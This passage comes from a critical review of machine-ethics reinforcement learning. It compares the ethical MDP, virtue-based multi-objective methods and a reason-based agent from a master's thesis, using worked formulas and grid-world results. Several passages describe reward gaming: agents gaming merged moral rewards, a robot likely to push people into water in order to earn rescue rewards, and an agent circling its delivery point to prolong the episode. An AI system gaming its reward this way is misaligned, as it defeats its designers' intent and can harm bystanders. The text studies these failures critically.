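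Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) offer a partial answer in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They keep many candidate explanations of how the world works and use a cautious but plausible one to bound the probability of harm. However, they take the safety specification as given.

In the Civility Game, the world model is right because the designers invented the world, but the specification is in doubt. For a robot on a real street, both would be in doubt.

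### A critique from virtue ethics

Some critics in machine ethics think that ethics should not be encoded in either rules or rewards. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) finds rule-based methods brittle because designers have to write the principles in advance, and those principles often fail when a situation is ambiguous or conditions change. Rules can also make an agent comply without giving it lasting habits. Reward-based methods often combine several moral considerations into one number, which hides the trade-offs and encourages the agent to game the measure. Moral objectives also usually have no common scale, so the result depends on how the designer scaled them.

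The ethical MDP takes rules as its input and produces a single number, so the complaints about scale and gaming both apply to it. The embedding resolves the problem of scale between ethics and the task, but not between good deeds that compete for the agent's time. The gaming problem also remains.

Ghasemi and Crowley still recommend multi-objective reinforcement learning, the family that includes the ethical MDP. They want each virtue to have its own reward, without merging the rewards early. The designer then looks at the *Pareto set*, the policies that cannot be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

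The Pareto set shows the trade-offs but doesn't settle them. In the 2021 Civility Game, all three published policies belong to this set. The Unethical policy has the highest individual return, the Ethical policy has the highest evaluative return, and the Regimented policy has an individual return between the two and breaks no norm. The designer still has to reject the Unethical policy, which hits people. Requiring a normative return of 0, one of the minimum levels that Ghasemi and Crowley suggest, rules it out, but the designer then has to choose between the other two. Ghasemi and Crowley say that the choice of a policy from the Pareto set is underdetermined. The ethical embedding makes that choice automatically by putting ethics first, which is also a moral decision.

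They prefer virtue ethics, in which an agent's good conduct comes from stable dispositions that last when incentives or companions change. They suggest that agents could pick up such dispositions by observing imperfect but decent examples. They also discuss an earlier method, affinity-based reinforcement learning. The designer writes a *prior*, a policy that represents virtuous conduct, and penalises the agent for departing from it. The penalty subtracted from the agent's reward is λ times the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and the prior's.

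Consider a single choice between honesty and dishonesty, where dishonesty gains the agent T points and the prior is honest 90 per cent of the time. If the agent is honest with probability p, it maximises

T·(1 − p) − λ·(p − 0.9)²

which gives

p = 0.9 − T ÷ 2λ

With T = 2, the agent is honest 80 per cent of the time when λ is 10 and 89 per cent when λ is 100. It never reaches the prior of 90 per cent. In the experiments that Ghasemi and Crowley describe, the agent's honesty also approached the prior as λ grew. But if the operator multiplies the task reward by ten, T becomes 20, and at λ = 10 the agent is never honest. The method therefore has the scale problem that the ethical embedding was designed to remove.

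The prior is also a specification, since somebody has to say what a virtuous agent would do. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that it is hard to write one for complex problems and to choose λ. They also propose a larger conceptual framework, which they have not tested, in which a filter of non-negotiable rules comes first and a learned component then chooses between a virtue-based policy and a utilitarian one. The filter needs the kind of rule that they call brittle. They also ask whether any reinforcement-learning agent can avoid reducing ethics to one number. If none can, they suggest, the fault may lie with standard reinforcement learning and not with particular algorithms.

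### Reasons instead of rewards

Lisa Dargasz's master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, objects to reward-based ethics more directly and tests an alternative against the Barcelona method. She argues that putting numbers on outcomes commits a method's users to *consequentialism*, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether every moral theory can be restated in consequentialist terms. Her objection is weaker against the ethical MDP than against other reward methods, because the ethical MDP's norms penalise the act of hitting somebody as well as the injury.

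Her other objection is that the reward values determine how moral conflicts are resolved, without anybody deciding how they should be. In her example, a delivery robot has to cross a narrow bridge to rescue somebody who is drowning, but it may knock somebody else into the water if it pushes past them. Suppose a rescue had a reward of 5, knocking the person in had a penalty of 1, and half of all pushes did so. The expected loss would be 0.5 from rushing, and 5 times the chance of drowning in that step from waiting one step. The robot would start to rush when the chance of drowning passed 0.1, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.11 could reverse its behaviour, though nobody would think that the difference matters morally.

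Dargasz recognises that any agent that takes risk into account has such a threshold, but argues that a person should choose it deliberately and that this is very hard to do by adjusting rewards.

The agent reasons with explicit rules such as "if somebody is in the water, rescue them", an approach that builds on the work of the philosopher John Horty. When rules conflict, a ranking decides which one applies. When the agent goes wrong, a *moral judge* names the reason it overlooked, and the agent adds that reason to its rules. Separate neural networks handle delivering packages, rescuing people, and blocking moves that would probably push somebody off the bridge.

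Dargasz trained this agent and an ethical-reward agent on a 7-by-7 grid. The judge taught the first agent that rescuing takes priority over not pushing.

| Result over 1,000 episodes | Reason-based agent | Ethical-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Penalties for pushing somebody | 44 | 0 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |

The reason-based agent pushed somebody in each of the 44 episodes where the two duties conflicted, as it had been taught. The ethical-reward agent waited a step for the bridge to clear, because it had learned that there was still time to save the drowning person. It had also learned where a walker always fell in and went there beforehand, which explains its extra rescues.

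Dargasz regards both behaviours as overfitting, in which the agent learned peculiarities of its training world. She is right about the second, since a real robot wouldn't know where somebody was going to fall. But most people would want a robot to wait when it has time, and the reason-based agent can't do this because its rules ignore the likely consequences. When Dargasz raised the chance of drowning to 0.3 per step and started every episode in the conflict, the agent still rushed. It pushed people in 450 of 1,000 episodes and rescued the drowning person in only 413. She accepts that this is a limitation.

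(If waiting delays the reward for a rescue, as the thesis says, then no policy achieves both the best normative return and the best evaluative return in this conflict. The existence condition therefore fails there, and the good behaviour of the ethical-reward agent came without a guarantee.)

Both agents put ethics before the task even when this seemed excessive. In one test, somebody was stuck in the water but in no danger. A slightly longer route would have let the robot deliver its package on the way to the rescue, but both agents took the shortest route to the person. Dargasz thinks the detour might well have been morally acceptable. The ethical-reward agent even learned to walk around its delivery point, because arriving ended the episode and so the chance of a rescue.

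The reason-based agent also depends on inputs that can be wrong. In the experiments, the moral judge is a program with fixed rules, which fits poorly with the aim of not settling ethics in advance. Dargasz wants people to take that role eventually, but doesn't know who should have the authority. She worries that relying on public opinion would commit the system to ethical relativism without anybody noticing, and suggests involving ethicists.

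The rewards for carrying out each duty are also written by hand. Dargasz points out that a reward for each rescue would probably teach the robot to push people into the water to rescue them, so she rewarded the agent only when nobody was left in the water. Her judge required the robot to stay off the bridge while somebody was on it, but the network had learned only to avoid collisions. The judge kept correcting the agent's reasoning, even though that reasoning already matched what the judge had taught. Here too, the specification problem has moved to the judge and to the rewards behind each rule.

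### Checking a specification and checking behaviour

How much the framework helps depends partly on whether people can check a list of norms more reliably than they can check an agent. A list is easier to read, but its errors can still be hard to see. The reward for each rescue seems harmless unless the reader thinks about what a robot could do to earn it. People can miss errors even in a short specification, since the practitioners who got the Hungry Thirsty reward wrong had only four numbers to check.

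Watching the agent can also miss rare harms. A harmful event that occurs on average once in a thousand episodes has a 37 per cent chance of not occurring in a thousand observed episodes (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the cause is a missing norm, someone who reads the list of norms might notice the omission in a minute.

The two checks catch different mistakes. In a small environment the designer can easily do both, because the algorithm produces the certified policy before anybody deploys the agent. The disagreement therefore matters most for large environments, where nobody can compute that policy and people would have to rely on the list and on samples of behaviour.

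### Completing the norms by revision

Defenders can grant that the first list of norms will be incomplete and reply that people will improve it. Whenever the agent follows a bad policy, the designer adds a norm and recomputes the weight. In a fixed finite environment, this process must end if each revision permanently rules out the bad policy and leaves at least one acceptable policy, because there are only finitely many bad policies. The robot that drove through the cycle lane and then through the waiting room needed two revisions.

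This is reassuring only if the rounds are few and harmless. There can be millions of policies, and outside a simulation every round begins when somebody notices harm. New streets also make new policies possible, and if Hart is right about rules, no list will ever cover them all.

Recomputing the weight is automatic but not always quick. On Dargasz's small grid, the required weight was 0.53 if the robot always started in the same place and 3.56 if it could start anywhere, because a robot about to deliver its package needs a strong incentive to turn back. On another map the weight was 1.95, and it rose to 2.2 when she moved the place where people fell in. After that change, the old agent rescued only 61 of 791 people, while an agent trained from scratch with the new weight rescued all 817 people who needed it.

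The new weight itself was no great obstacle. Under the theorem any larger weight also works, so a designer could have used 2.2 on both maps. The bigger burden was retraining the whole agent for 30,000 episodes, whereas the reason-based agent needed only a new rescue network, trained for 7,000. (It was not always so adaptable. When Dargasz moved somebody from one bridge to the other, it pushed people 438 times in 1,000 episodes until she had retrained two of its networks.)

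On a 9-by-9 grid with three bridges and four people, computing the ethical weight took longer than the two-hour limit. The reason-based agent learned the same map and received 568 rescue rewards in the 577 episodes that called for a rescue. Revision by recomputing is therefore practical only for toy worlds at present, and using it elsewhere will require faster algorithms.

### The word "guarantee"

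In the summary of their 2021 paper, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that in their environments it is "formally guaranteed that an agent learns to behave ethically". The body of the paper makes clear that they assume a reward specification. In 2022 they also say that they use "ethical" and "value-aligned" interchangeably, which they call an abuse of language. A researcher who reads the definitions will understand the guarantee correctly, and "ethical" is used no more loosely here than "correct" is in program verification.

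A care-home manager choosing a robot will not read the definitions and may take "guarantee" to mean that the robot will behave well, but the agent trained on the inverted version of civility has the same guarantee. The Barcelona papers don't test how buyers understand the word, so the extent of the misunderstanding is unknown. A supplier could easily reduce the risk by stating that the robot is guaranteed to follow a particular list of norms in a particular model of the building, and printing the list. The manager could then check whether the list covers a resident who has fallen.
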